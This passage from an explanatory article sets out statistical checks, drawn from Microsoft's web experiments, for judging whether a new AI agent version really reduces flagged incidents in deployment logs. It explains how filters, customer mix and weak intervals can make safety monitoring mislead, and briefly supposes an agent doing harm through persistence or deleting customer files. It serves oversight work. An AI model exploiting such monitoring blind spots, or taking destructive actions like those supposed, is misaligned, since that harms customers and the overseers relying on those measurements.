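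Removing the largest customers works only if a few customers account for most of the new sessions. If one new customer supplied all 50,000 new sessions, removing it would return the rate to 2.0%. If 5,000 new customers ran ten sessions each, removing the five largest customers would leave the fall almost unchanged.

This check should never become a permanent filter. Microsoft's web analysts often cap extreme counts because a million clicks from one person usually result from a logging error. A thousand flagged sessions from one customer might also result from a logging error, but they could be the most serious incident of the month.

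### A/A tests

An A/A test compares a system with itself. The analyst randomly splits users of the same version into two groups and runs the usual comparison. Any difference is due to chance, so about 5% of such tests should give a p-value below 0.05.

Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* explains how to do this with stored logs. A hash function turns each user's identifier into an apparently random number, which determines the user's group. The analyst records the p-value, changes the function's starting value and repeats the process. For one healthy metric, 9 of 200 simulated tests gave p-values below 0.05, close to the expected 10.

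A safety team could take a month of logs from one agent version and repeatedly split them at random into two groups, keeping each customer's sessions together. With a design effect of 10, a test that treats sessions as independent would find a significant difference in about 54% of the splits, instead of the expected 5%. The team would know that its intervals were too narrow without estimating the intracluster correlation.

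A single extreme user produces a different pattern in the p-values. In one of Microsoft's metrics, duplicated records gave one user over a million clicks, and all 200 p-values were close to 0.32. Suppose that user has M clicks, everyone else has almost none, and each group has n users. The group averages then differ by about M/n. The standard error of that difference is also about M/n, so even a real improvement would be almost impossible to detect. The test statistic is always close to 1 or −1, and the p-value is close to 0.32 because a standard normal variable is more than 1 away from zero about 32% of the time.

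Metrics based on very rare events are also unreliable. Only 15 users had performed the action that another metric measured, so the 200 tests produced just eight different p-values. Microsoft advises dropping such a metric or at least not relying on it. If four break-ins occurred at four different customers, about one random split in eight would put all four in the same group, so even the most uneven result would not be statistically significant.

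Microsoft found that 10–15% of a typical product's metrics failed this test. But passing it wouldn't protect the team in the example, because a random split gives both groups a similar mix of new and existing customers. The team could also compare pairs of earlier months in which the agent, scanner and logger didn't change. If the flagged rate often moves by half a point between such months, a half-point fall after an update is weak evidence.

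### Sample ratio mismatch

If the company gives the new model to a random half of its users, new and existing customers will be spread about evenly between the versions. The remaining danger is that records go missing from one group. A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and recorded group sizes that is too large to be chance. The usual test is

χ² = Σ (recorded − planned)² / planned

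Suppose the plan is to have 50,000 users in each group, but the logs contain 50,600 and 49,400. The chi-squared statistic is 2 × 600² / 50,000 = 14.4, with a p-value of about 0.00015. The same percentages among 1,000 users would be unremarkable.

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, from Microsoft, gives a p-value threshold of 0.0005 for this check, and Microsoft's system withholds an experiment's results until the experiment passes. In one analysis, about 6% of Microsoft's experiments failed. In an MSN test, increasing the number of rotating images from 12 to 16 appeared to reduce engagement, because some users became so active that a filter mistook them for bots and removed them. After Microsoft fixed the filter, the result reversed.

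If a filter removes sessions with thousands of tool calls from an agent's log as probable tests, it will remove more sessions from a more persistent agent, perhaps including those in which the persistence did harm.

The test has to count whatever the company randomised, which here is users. The number of sessions can legitimately differ, because people may use a better agent more often, but this difference can still distort a rate per session. When MSN made links open in a new tab, its homepage appeared to load 8.32% more slowly. People no longer returned with the back button, which removed many fast reloads from the log and left the homepage with 7.8% fewer loads in total. Similarly, an agent that lets people handle small chores within an existing session could remove many short, harmless sessions, which would raise the share of flagged sessions without any extra incidents.

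### Deciding between versions

Even with a random split, stopping the test as soon as the new version looks better produces false improvements. If a team tests the accumulating data at ten evenly spaced times, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19%. The team can fix the end date in advance or use a method designed for repeated testing, such as Li's bets.

A team should repeat an experiment if its result falls just inside the usual threshold for significance. Dmitriev and colleagues report that a key Bing metric improved with a p-value of 0.029, but the improvement disappeared when Microsoft repeated the experiment with twice the traffic. They also warn that early effects may fade. A prompt in the Edge browser increased clicks on the first visit but had no significant effect on later ones. People might similarly watch a new agent closely for a week and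 then relax, so a team should check the effect for each week separately.

The chosen metric may also be too loosely related to the outcome that matters. Some Xbox promotions attracted many more clicks without increasing revenue. A new safeguard could produce more flags without preventing more incidents. The team should follow cases from the flag to human review, confirmation and a fix, and report a rate for each step.

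Some tools already compare agents before release. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes one, agentrial, which runs an agent repeatedly and calculates a Wilson interval for each score. It compares versions with Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts, and also checks for gradual drift. The team testing the agent chooses the tasks, so it can give both versions the same ones and keep changes in the customer mix from affecting the comparison. The team still has to find out whether those tasks resemble its customers' tasks.

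### Results in the example and evidence on agents

| Check | Result in the model-update example | Evidence on agents so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Gives a hint, since the population changed | Guides to benchmark logs recommend it |
| Counts | Misses it | Exposed missing requests in Vanik's logs |
| Versions | Misses it, since only the model changed | Proposal for agent logs; anchors tested on chats and summaries |
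| Units | Gives a hint, since flags rose by 250 | Proposal from web experiments and cluster trials |
| User mix | Catches it, with 2.0% in both months | Proposal from population statistics |
| Intervals | Misses it, with z still 3.0 at a design effect of 10 | Anthropic and METR have used clustered methods on Claude Code logs |
| Scanner error | Misses it and makes the fall look larger | Tested on benchmark runs, where reusing old error rates failed |
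| Coverage | Misses it | Proposal from web telemetry |
| Large customers | Catches it only if the new sessions are concentrated | Proposal from outlier checks |
| A/A test | Misses it | Proposal from web experiments |
| Sample ratio | Doesn't apply without a planned split | Proposal from web experiments |

A "proposal" here is a check that has worked well elsewhere, but for which it is hard to find a published test on the logs of deployed agents. Companies may well use some of these checks internally. The evidence for the full sequence is weaker than for the individual checks, because nobody appears to have measured how often running all of them leads a team to a better decision.

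### Privacy, delay and small deployers

Several checks require linking sessions to a customer, and linked records reveal more than separate ones. For most of the calculations, the analyst needs only one row per customer, with the month they signed up and their numbers of sessions and flags. This is enough to hold the customer mix fixed, calculate clustered intervals and remove large customers. A random code can replace the customer's name. The code has to stay the same until the comparison is finished so that the analyst can tell existing customers from new ones, but the company can delete it afterwards.

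Checking the scanner is more intrusive because people have to read sessions. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. This reduces the privacy risk but doesn't eliminate it, since a transcript without names can still describe a project that only one company would have. Asking for consent protects privacy better, but then the labelled sessions come only from customers who agree.

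Checks should not delay the response to an emergency. If an agent is deleting a customer's files, the company should stop it before calculating a fixed-mix rate. Microsoft uses alerts to catch problems in experiments early, and Dmitriev and colleagues describe shutting experiments down automatically after large unexpected changes in either direction. A company can likewise pause an agent automatically and then run the checks. It can wait until they are finished to announce that the new version is safer.

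Rate-based alarms are slow. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combined a few human labels with a model's labels to monitor a question-answering system. The error rate passed its limit at step 280, but the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for a rival method. When a moderately harmful behaviour seems to be increasing, it is often easy and sensible to return to the old version while the team investigates, unless the old version has worse faults.

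Small deployers have the strongest objection because they have too few sessions to measure low incident rates precisely. A company with 500 independent sessions and no incidents can show only that its incident rate is probably below 0.6%, by the rule of three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 independent sessions with the old version and as many with the new one, which at 500 sessions a month would take more than four months for each. It would do better to read every flagged session and try both versions on a fixed set of its own tasks before switching. Kirgis and colleagues point out that deployers know best which risks matter in their work, so even a short list of tasks could be valuable.

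The vendor can combine records from many small customers. If 200 companies run 500 sessions each and the intracluster correlation is 0.05, their 100,000 sessions provide about as much information as 3,900 independent ones. If no incidents were found, the upper limit on the incident rate would be roughly 0.08%. That limit would apply to the average customer, but a company that gives its agent unusual permissions could still have a much higher rate.
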